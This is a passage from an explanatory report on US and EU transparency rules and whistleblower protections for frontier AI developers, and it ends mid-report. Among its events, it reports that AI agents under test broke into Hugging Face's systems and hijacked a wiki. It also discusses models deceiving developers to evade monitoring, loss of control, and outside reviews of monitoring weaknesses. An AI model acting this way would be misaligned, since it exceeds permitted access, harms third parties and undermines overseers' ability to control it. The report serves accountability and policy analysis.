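# Transparency rules and whistleblower protections for AI labs, and whether their benefits last

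## What AI companies know that outsiders do not

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, train the most capable artificial intelligence models. Policy writers call them frontier developers, and California's law sets the threshold at models that take more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Before the public can use a new model, the company's staff spend weeks or months measuring what it can do, trying to make it misbehave, building safeguards against the failures they find and judging whether the safeguards work. Outsiders see the finished product and whatever the company publishes about the testing.

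Lawmakers have tried to bring more of that knowledge out by requiring companies to disclose it and by protecting employees who report it. Whistleblower protections owe much of their political force to the revelation in 2024 that OpenAI had been pressing departing staff to promise never to criticise the company.

### The information gap

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that AI companies had nonpublic information about the capabilities and limits of their systems, the adequacy of their protective measures, and the level of risk for different kinds of harm. The companies had only weak duties to share some of this with governments, the signers wrote, and no duty to share any of it with civil society.

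A group of academics whom California's governor had asked for advice came to a similar view a year later. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) found "systemic opacity" in the industry. They thought outsiders knew too little about where companies get their data, how they handle safety and security, how they test models before release, and how those models affect the world afterwards.

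Every industry keeps commercial secrets, but some features of AI widen the gap between what companies and outsiders know. Outsiders cannot buy a model that is still in testing, the way a regulator can buy a car to crash-test it. In *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*, Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025) also point to how quickly models improve, how hard it is to see how they work inside, and the shortage of technical staff in government. Bullock and Arnold argue in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (2025) that often only the people who helped build a model can recognise its dangers.

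In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed its part only after Hugging Face had announced the breach, according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, Turner and Scorah, 2026), a commentary that argues for stronger outside checks. OpenAI's agents also hijacked a German wiki site that year. The company reportedly knew about the hijacking for months, and the public learned of it from independent researchers, according to *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026).

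Some OpenAI employees may have foreseen the Hugging Face breach. Twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to OpenAI in October that two employees had warned executives, months earlier, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. This account is third-hand, since Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, described the lawmakers' letter, and the lawmakers took the story from the *New York Times*. If the account is right, executives heard the warning but no regulator had the chance to act on it.

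Companies sometimes narrow the gap voluntarily, but they then decide how much access to give. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI let two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine what had happened for six days. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later promised outside evaluators "employee level" access. The pilot programme appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

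### Two safeguards that depend on each other

A transparency rule legally requires a company to disclose information, either to the public or only to a government body. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, contains several such rules.

A whistleblower is an insider who reports suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone who can act on it. Whistleblowers risk retaliation, such as dismissal, demotion, loss of pay or equity, and lawsuits. Lawyers call a report a protected disclosure if the law forbids an employer to punish someone for making it. Whether a report qualifies usually depends on its subject, who received it, and whether the employee had reasonable grounds for believing it.

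Whistleblower protection mostly works after the fact. The law cannot stop a manager from dismissing someone, but LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that the dismissed employee can typically sue or complain to a government agency, and ask for money or for the job back. The hope is that this prospect will deter employers from retaliating and encourage employees to speak.

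Whether the law protects a whistleblower can depend on who receives the report. At the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, over alleged sharing of information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. The three say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company. Charlie Bullock, who co-wrote *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, wrote on social media that he had no firm view of the firings, but that California law protects reports made to the government or within the company, not reports to private third parties or the press. Nolan, who quotes him, concludes that the researchers would probably not qualify legally as whistleblowers. Bullock also thinks the law probably should not cover such disclosures.

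Transparency rules and whistleblower protections each make up for a weakness in the other. Under a transparency rule, the company writes its own disclosures. An official who reads a summary of safety tests cannot easily tell if the tests went differently, but an employee who ran them can. Bommasani and colleagues therefore treat whistleblower protection as a transparency tool, under the motto "trust but verify".

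Whistleblower protections also depend on disclosure rules, because most whistleblower statutes protect reports of lawbreaking. According to Wilson and colleagues, OpenAI employees who complained to the federal securities regulator in 2024 had to argue that the company had misled investors by failing to keep its public promises about safety, because it had no legal duty to disclose. By that logic, employees of a company that had promised nothing would have no violation to report, even if it built something just as dangerous. A legal duty to disclose gives employees a violation to report when a company doesn't comply. Repealing that duty therefore reduces what they can safely report, even if the whistleblower statute stays the same.

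### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on OpenAI's governance and safety teams for two years, focusing on forecasting. In April 2024 he announced his resignation on the forum LessWrong because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most mental work. On 11 May he commented that he had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. The equity he believed he had given up was about 85% of his family's net worth. AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, reports in its case study *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* that news outlets valued the equity at $1.7 million to $2 million.

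Six days later the journalist Kelsey Piper published the terms in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (2024). The agreement forbade former employees to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who declined to sign it, or who broke it, could lose all their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned. At a start-up, these can be worth far more than the salary.

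The ban on mentioning the agreement helps explain how it stayed hidden. According to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, whom AIWI quotes, everybody before Kokotajlo had signed and then could not talk about it. Outsiders therefore could not tell a former employee with no complaints from one who had signed away the right to make them. Kokotajlo refused to sign, so he could criticise OpenAI, but he still could not reveal its secrets because he had promised confidentiality when he joined.

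On 22 May Vox published a second article, based on leaked documents. In two cases departing employees had seven days to sign their exit papers, and an OpenAI representative told an employee who wanted two more weeks that not signing "could impact your equity". After another former employee hired a lawyer, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his shares and instead told him it would exclude him from future share sales. OpenAI was a private company and its staff could generally sell shares only when it arranged a sale, so excluding him would have had nearly the same effect as cancelling his shares. OpenAI told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell on the same terms wherever they worked, and that it did not expect this to change.

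By then the company had already begun to back down. Altman had apologised on 18 May and said that he had not known about the threat to equity. Vox found his signature on incorporation papers from April 2023 that gave OpenAI wide powers to take equity back. On 23 May the company told former employees in writing that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not do so, and it released them from non-disparagement agreements unless these were mutual, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). AIWI cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed such agreements.

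OpenAI maintains that it never took anybody's shares. That may well be true, but it is a weak defence, because a company doesn't need to carry out a threat if nearly everyone gives in to it. Six days of press coverage, with no visible involvement from a court or regulator, ended a practice that by the company's own account had been in its paperwork since 2019.

### The letter and the complaint

The open letter from thirteen current and former employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, followed on 4 June. Six signed anonymously, including four who still worked at OpenAI. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known researchers in the field, endorsed it. OpenAI had announced twelve days before the letter appeared that it was dropping its agreements, though Wilson and colleagues credit the signers with making it do so.

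The signers asked AI companies for broader commitments. They wanted companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism over risks, set up an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and let staff raise concerns in public as long as they protected trade secrets. Their boldest request was that companies not punish people who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed, though they accepted that once a proper anonymous channel existed, employees should try it first. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that debate was important, and it pointed to an anonymous hotline it had opened in the spring. Google did not answer reporters' questions.

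In July the press learned that one or more anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers had also complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets. SEC rules forbid companies to impede people from reporting possible securities violations to it. The whistleblowers' lawyers set out four alleged breaches in Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024):

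- The ban on disparagement made no exception for reports to the SEC.
- Employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.
- Employees had to keep secret the very agreements that broke the rules.
- Employees had to waive the rewards that Congress had created for whistleblowers.

They asked the SEC to inspect every such contract, fine OpenAI and make the company tell past and present staff about their rights.

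The complaint seemed to have a fair chance. The SEC treats an agreement that discourages reporting as a violation even if the employer never enforces it, and in 2023 it had fined the investment firm D. E. Shaw $10 million over confidentiality terms with no exception for SEC whistleblowers, as Legal Dive noted. OpenAI answered that its policy already protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures and that it had removed the offending terms. The SEC would not say whether a complaint existed. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican who has long worked on whistleblower law, then asked Altman, among other things, how many employees had sought the company's permission to speak to federal authorities and how often it had agreed (Grassley, 2024). The public has never learned whether the SEC took any action.

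### Dangers that broke no law

The SEC complaint was about contracts, but the signers of the letter feared the technology, and the law offered almost no protection for raising that fear. Hilton and colleagues wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient because they "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks in question were not yet regulated.

The law in 2024 bears them out. Most frontier developers have their headquarters in California, which has a strong general whistleblower statute. It protects public and private employees who report a violation of any federal, state or local law, but it does not cover reports of a grave danger that is lawful. Aviation, nuclear power, mining and food safety each had a federal whistleblower law, but AI had none. Courts in most states also bar employers from firing someone in violation of "public policy", but Wilson and colleagues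 found that these courts have required the whistleblower to name a specific statute that the employer broke. Trade secret law has the same limit, since a 2016 federal act lets people disclose trade secrets in confidence to officials or a lawyer only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

Bullock and Arnold describe a hypothetical case in which a company's internal tests show that its new model, with a little coaxing, can plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds safeguards that its staff think anyone could get around, releases the model and gives the public a false account of the test results. An inventive prosecutor might find a charge that fits after a disaster, but until then it is highly uncertain that the company has broken any law. It is therefore doubtful that an employee fired for quietly telling a government agency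 would have any legal recourse. If a transparency rule required an honest account of the tests, the false account would be a violation, and California's existing whistleblower statute would protect the employee who reported it.

Stephen Kohn, the lawyer behind the SEC complaint, argued that AI employees could already raise such concerns under certain state laws, Whistleblower Network News reported. New York, for example, protects reports of serious and specific dangers to public health or safety, and Illinois has a similar rule. But these laws do little for an engineer in San Francisco. Employees also have little reason to risk their savings on a right that only might hold up in court, which is why LawAI considers even an unenforceable secrecy agreement a powerful deterrent.

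OpenAI gave up its own clauses, but its competitors remained free to write new ones. According to AIWI, when the nonprofit Future of Life Institute graded companies in January 2026 on whether their secrecy agreements allow safety whistleblowing, Anthropic scored ten out of ten, OpenAI and Google seven, and Meta and xAI zero. Since OpenAI's change, lawmakers have begun to replace company promises with statutes, starting with SB 53, and critics already argue that public alarm and industry pressure will weaken these laws. Do transparency rules and whistleblower protections reduce the risks of advanced AI, and will that reduction survive political pressure?

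## What transparency rules require and how they are meant to reduce risk

Transparency rules for AI companies come in four kinds, which differ in who gets the information and when:

- Publication rules make a company put documents on its website, where anyone can read them.
- Confidential reporting rules make it send information to a government office that keeps it from the public.
- Incident reporting rules make it notify an authority, within a deadline, after something has gone wrong.
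- Verification rules make it open its records or models to people who do not work for it, so that they can check its account.

A document reduces risk only if someone acts differently because of it. In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil studied disclosure laws on subjects such as restaurant hygiene, toxic pollution and car safety. They describe a cycle in which a company discloses a fact, people who care about it change their decisions, and the company notices and responds. Restaurants in Los Angeles County, for example, have to post a hygiene grade that customers can see as they choose where to eat. Some customers avoid restaurants with a C, which gives the owners a reason to clean their kitchens. Fung, Graham and Weil concluded that disclosure works best when, like the hygiene grade, it fits into choices people already make.

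For AI it helps to split the cycle into five links:

1. The company measures the danger and keeps a record.
2. It discloses truthfully what it found.
3. Someone competent reads the disclosure.
4. That person can do something about it.
5. The company changes its conduct, because of what the reader does or might do.

Most AI rules leave companies to assess themselves and report the results, whereas in Los Angeles a county inspector checks restaurants and assigns their grades.

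### Who and what SB 53 covers

California's SB 53 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025) combines publication, confidential reporting and incident reporting, but it doesn't require outside verification. It covers frontier developers, which are companies that have trained or started to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any fine-tuning after the first training run. The heaviest duties fall only on large frontier developers, which also had more than $500 million in gross revenue, together with their affiliates, in the previous calendar year.

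Most of these duties concern catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or escaping the control of its developer or user. A fall in share value does not count as property damage. The definition also excludes harms that build up slowly across millions of users, however large the total, because no single incident causes them.

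### Publication

Large developers have to write a safety framework, publish it and follow it. The framework must cover ten topics, including:

- the thresholds the company uses to decide that a model has dangerous capabilities
- the safeguards it then applies
- its use of outside evaluators
- its protection of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy
- its handling of risks from models it uses internally

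The company has to review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification.

The duty to follow the framework probably matters more than the duty to publish it. As legislators noted, the major developers had already published such documents voluntarily, but they could easily drop those commitments. Now they can be fined for breaking them. Still, legislators set no minimum for what developers must promise, so cautious lawyers have a reason to keep the promises vague.

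Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. For smaller developers, the report covers basic facts, such as the release date, intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They can put all of this in the system card, the technical document companies already tend to publish with a new model.

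For such a report to make anyone safer, the company first has to run tests that could reveal a danger. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it assesses risk but not to run any particular test, so a company may have nothing to disclose because it never ran the test that would have found the danger. The company then has to report the results honestly. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about whether they are following their frameworks. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. That seems right in a science this young, but it means that a sincere mistake breaks no law. Companies may also redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the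 full text for five years.

Few customers can tell a thorough biological-weapons test from a superficial one, so in practice the audience for these reports is researchers, journalists, competitors and officials. Even a customer who understands a report has little reason to act on it. A diner protects herself by avoiding a dirty kitchen, but someone who picks the AI model that writes the best code loses almost nothing by ignoring its weapons tests, because if the tests missed something, the victims will mostly be other people. Publication therefore has to work mainly through embarrassment, prosecutors and lawmakers rather than consumer choice.

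### Confidential reporting

Companies use new models in their own research before selling them, and they don't have to publish a release report for a model they never sell. SB 53 therefore requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies.

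These summaries are exempt from California's public-records law, as are incident reports and reports from whistleblowers. The office must also restrict the summaries to staff who need to know. Legislators wanted the documents kept confidential because they might contain information that could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. Secrecy may also strengthen the second link, since a company can describe a weakness to an official without revealing it to hackers and competitors.

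But because the quarterly summaries are secret, outsiders can't correct mistakes in them or tell whether the office understood them. SB 53 doesn't give the office power to order a company to change a safeguard or delay a model. The statute expressly lets the office forward incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but it has no matching clause for the summaries. An official who reads an alarming summary can ask the company questions and hope it will act to ease the regulator's concerns.

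### Incident reporting

Any frontier developer, large or small, must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also file reports.

An incident report goes to someone whose job is to respond, so a response depends less on a reader happening to notice the problem. An authority that learns of an incident early can warn other companies and potential victims, and one that collects many reports can spot patterns that no single company would see. From January 2027, the office must send the legislature and governor an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about incidents.

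The chain is most likely to break at the definition. SB 53 counts four things as critical safety incidents:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

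So if a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the best model in the world and nobody got hurt, the theft would not count. Only the clause on deception doesn't require injury or a catastrophe, and it depends on whether the risk has "materially" increased, which the company judges first. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, expected similar problems with a proposed federal framework for AI. It cited a 2022 federal law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years later, officials had still not settled what counts as a reportable incident under that law.

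### The penalties

The attorney general can ask a court to fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Under Business and Professions Code section 22757.15, violations include failing to publish or send a required document, making a banned statement, failing to report an incident, and failing to follow the developer's own framework. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, so people injured by a model cannot.

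The clause covers only large developers. A smaller developer that hides a critical incident breaks the law but faces no fine under this clause. A company needs more than $500 million in annual revenue to count as large, so the maximum fine for one violation is always less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. A deliberate cover-up could involve several violations, and the bad publicity might well cost more than the fine. Still, the amount alone would not deter a company that thought an honest report would delay an important release.

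### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York and Illinois have adopted the same basic design, with the same thresholds for computing and revenue. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and, on 27 March 2026, signed amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), companies will have to report an incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. They therefore can't postpone the deadline by investigating for weeks before confirming the incident.

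New York also did more to ensure that someone competent reads the reports. They will go to a new office, funded by large developers, in the Department of Financial Services, which has regulated banks' cybersecurity for almost a decade. Developers need the department's agreement to send summaries on internal use less often than quarterly. The department can also write rules and may consider extra reporting requirements, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes. Legislators removed the original bill's requirement for outside auditors.

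Illinois SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 7 July 2026, requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028. This is the first such requirement in the United States. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the terms. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the audit's result. The developer must give the auditor unredacted versions of everything it published under the law, along with any other material reasonably necessary for the audit. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

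All three states let companies meet certain duties by complying with an equivalent federal standard, if the state approves one. In Illinois, that standard would also have to require audits at least as rigorous as the state's, according to DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

In the European Union, the AI Act imposes the duties, and a company can show that it complies by signing the code of practice for general-purpose AI. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for AI company staff, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories to the code's safety chapter. Meta declined to sign and has to prove compliance some other way. The code covers harmful manipulation as well as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Its incident rules are also broader than California's, because signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach,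 including the theft of model weights, within five days even if nobody is hurt.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits January 2028 | August 2025 for signatories; enforcement scheduled from August 2026 |
| Training threshold (operations) | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^25, under the AI Act |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
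| Outside verification | Company describes its own practice | Company describes its own practice | Annual independent audit | Independent evaluators for most new models |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |

### The case for "trust but verify"

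SB 53 grew partly out of the California expert report by Bommasani and colleagues. They reasoned that companies know the most about their own models, so lawmakers should use that expertise instead of prescribing tests that would soon be out of date. But companies also have an interest in the results, so independent people need to be able to check them. They recommended legal protection for outside evaluators, whistleblower protections, public disclosure and a system for reporting harm.

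They supported this with cases from consumer products and energy. Tobacco companies' own researchers had evidence linking smoking to cancer in the 1950s, but the companies publicly disputed the link for decades. Exxon's scientists began projecting global warming in the late 1970s, and their projections proved largely accurate, but the company publicly stressed how uncertain the science was. A duty to publish a summary might not have helped much, because the executives responsible for these public statements would also have approved the summary.

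The analogy with tobacco is imperfect because tobacco companies hid evidence that their products were already killing people, while the evidence about catastrophic AI risk consists largely of test results and forecasts, on which honest experts disagree. This makes it harder to tell whether a company has withheld a finding or just interpreted it generously. Independent checking is therefore more difficult, but also more useful, since a company can give a biased reading of ambiguous evidence without saying anything false.

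SB 53 relies more on trusting companies than on verifying their claims. It gives no official a right to inspect a model or demand the raw results of a test. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to implementing such laws, says the "trust but verify" approach empowers government bodies to check what companies claim. It also says California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and get enough information about serious incidents to the government. Singer was also a lead writer of the expert report.

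*California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes two new California laws, one that creates a voluntary class of state-approved auditors and another that requires people who audit AI to register with the state from 2029. Neither requires developers to undergo an audit. On 18 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered agencies to draw up recommendations on mandatory verification, auditors embedded in companies, emergency shutdown and wider incident reporting. The order revived parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). His office announced the next steps on 18 November (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026), but mandatory standards would still need to become law.

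### What METR saw that the public did not

A voluntary review in October 2026 gives some idea of what verification adds. Anthropic had published a report in August that said its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developers did not intend. The company let METR, the evaluation nonprofit that had also examined the Hugging Face breach, read a fuller internal version.

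In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave a best guess that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training had made them safe. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

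Anthropic had a good reason for withholding such details: a precise account of how to evade a monitor is useful to attackers, and future models might learn from it if it was in their training data. SB 53 allows redactions on similar grounds. But because those details were missing, a careful reader of the public version could have come away with too favourable a view of the monitoring, even if every sentence in that version was true. A ban on false statements does little to prevent this, but a reviewer with access to the full text can correct it.

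METR based its review only on Anthropic's report, without the company's underlying data, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or redacted any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions while the company reviewed their text.

METR's access has since grown. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" because it could not publish everything relevant to safety. One of the team's first results was *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which looked at how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was removing information that could help competitors move faster. METR was free to share its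 main conclusions and to say that it had relied on redacted evidence. Its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July had been low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Readers learn that an outsider disagrees with Anthropic about the threshold, but they cannot see much of the evidence and have to trust METR's judgement.

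Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. METR shares a research centre with some AI company staff and acknowledges strong social ties to people in the industry. Gyges thinks such ties would disqualify many METR staff if they were accountants auditing a bank. He also argues that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has.

The point about authority is hard to dispute, and a legal duty like Illinois's would fix that problem. But an Illinois auditor has a narrower job than the one METR gave itself, which was to assess whether the risk was actually low. The auditor checks whether a company has substantially complied with the law, including its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass. Auditors may also be hard to find. Latham & Watkins expects a small pool at first, because traditional auditors lack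 expertise in AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack auditing experience or the required independence.

### Does disclosure become paperwork?

A sceptic might still expect little from the rules, because companies will learn which phrases satisfy the law, lawyers will remove anything informative, and officials will merely file the results. SB 53 leaves plenty of room for this because companies write their own frameworks, choose their own tests and summarise their own findings. Moses complains that companies' risk reports consistently underestimate threats and leave out important information. A mandatory government test can become a formality too. Under the federal proposal that the Institute for Security and Technology examined, the government would have to evaluate each model before release but could not block the release, and the company could go ahead if the evaluators missed their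 deadline. The institute concluded that such a rule would constrain companies only to the extent that the agency had the staff and tools to keep up.

One reply is that real disclosures have contained more than boilerplate. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz finds unflattering admissions in the August document. These include that Anthropic had trained directly on misaligned behaviour during a production training run, and that it had in one instance run unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. This is decent evidence that a company can publish something worth reading, but weaker evidence about the law's effect, because SB 53 requires only summaries of risk assessments, and Anthropic, which has invited in outside evaluators, is probably not typical of companies that would prefer to reveal little.

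Even dull documents are useful, because an employee can report a false one as a violation. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues add that lawmakers don't yet know which safety rules would work, and that SB 53 is supposed to produce the evidence they need to write better ones. This longer-term benefit depends on legislators reading the evidence and passing new rules, which could take years.

So the sceptic is probably right about a reluctant company that only has to publish, but less so when an outsider can check the document against the facts. Brundage and colleagues (2026) say that outsiders still lack reliable ways to judge whether the leading developers' safety claims are accurate. METR's reviews are an early attempt to provide one. METR (2026) issued a second version of its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report because it expected the company to revise the public report. A corrected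 report is a modest gain, but it does not by itself change how the company builds or releases its models.

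## What a whistleblower law has to protect

METR could review only what Anthropic chose to show it. The employees who ran the tests already know the results, so the company's main way to keep them quiet is to make them afraid to talk. Whether a law removes that fear depends on details such as which dangers it covers, whom employees may tell, and what a dismissed employee gets back.

### California, Washington and Brussels

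California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects employees who report lawbreaking, which now includes breaches of SB 53. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, any employee is protected when reporting that a company hid a critical safety incident, ignored its own safety framework or misled the public about it. SB 53 also protects certain employees who report a catastrophic danger, even if the company has broken no law.

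No federal law does the same. In May 2025, three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792). PolicySoup's page on the bill lists it as still in committee. In June 2026, two of the sponsors, Republican Chuck Grassley and Democrat Chris Coons, tried to get the protections passed faster by offering nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes.

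The amendment, numbered 6115, was one of more than 200 that senators submitted on 24 June. The Congressional Record (2026) lists it as lying "on the table", which means that senators could call it up later. Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's version of the defence bill in July over the war in Iran, and the House passed its own by 216 votes to 212 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House bill with a Senate committee's draft, so the full Senate had probably not passed a bill by then. There is no sign that senators voted on the amendment. It could still become law, because congressional leaders often negotiate the final defence bill in private and can add text that neither chamber has voted on.

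The European Union's 2019 Whistleblower Directive requires every member state to protect people who report breaches of EU law on certain subjects. Article 87 of the AI Act adds breaches of that act from August 2026. Engineers in Dublin or Paris can rely on the directive, but probably not those in San Francisco.

| | California | S. 1792 (not law) | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Employees; for dangers that break no law, only those responsible for critical-incident risk | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Employees, contractors, suppliers' staff, shareholders, volunteers; also relatives and colleagues at risk |
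| Content | Any breach of law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | Breach of federal law, failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, or a security lapse | Breach of the AI Act |
| Recipients | Managers and internal investigators; any government agency for breaches; the attorney general or a federal authority for dangers | Managers and internal investigators, regulators, law enforcement, Congress | Internal channels and authorities; the public under certain conditions |
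| Belief | Reasonable cause | Reasonable belief | Reasonable grounds |
| Proof | Employer must justify the dismissal once the employee shows that the report contributed to it | Same as California | Employer must justify the dismissal once the employee shows a report and a harm |
| Remedies | Court orders, legal fees, damages (extent disputed), penalty of up to $10,000 | Job back, double back pay, damages, legal costs | Interim relief and full compensation under national law |
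| Contracts | No contract may prevent a protected report; arbitration allowed | Waivers and forced arbitration have no effect | Waivers and forced arbitration have no effect |
| Anonymity | Anonymous internal channel at large developers | No provision | Duty of confidentiality; each state decides whether to accept anonymous reports |
| Rewards | None | None | None required |

### The contractor

Suppose an AI company hires a biologist for six months to try to get weapons advice out of a new model. She succeeds, and the company releases the model with weak safeguards. She tells the attorney general, and the company then ends her contract.

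California law would probably not help her, because both SB 53 and the general statute cover only employees. LawAI thinks a contractor who works full-time for one company over a long period might persuade a court that she is an employee, but this would be harder after only six months. The gap is serious because AI companies often use contractors for this kind of testing. An earlier draft of SB 53 covered contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers, which LawAI called "close to ideal". *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments narrowed the group.

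S. 1792 would protect the biologist because it covers independent contractors and defines an employer as anyone who pays them for work. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) says the defence-bill amendment added contractors, but the original bill already included them.

But suppose she worked for a testing firm hired by the AI company. S. 1792 would stop the testing firm, as her employer, from punishing her, but it has no clear rule against the AI company dropping the firm. That risk might give the firm a strong reason to keep her quiet. The EU directive deals with this better because it protects both suppliers and their staff, and it counts the early cancellation of a contract as retaliation.

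The directive also protects a whistleblower's relatives. This matters because an employee who is willing to risk her own job may not be willing to risk her husband's, and LawAI points out that in the San Francisco Bay Area both members of a couple often work in AI.

Even among employees, SB 53's protection for reporting dangers covers only those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". No court has settled who they are, and the phrase could mean only a small safety team or include everyone who works on information security. The whistleblower clauses define a critical safety incident slightly more broadly than the reporting rules do, so a theft of model weights counts if it causes a loss of property, even when nobody is hurt. An engineer who guards the weights could therefore argue that she is responsible for managing the risk of such an incident,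 but she would be making that argument after losing her job.

### The engineer who fears a smaller disaster

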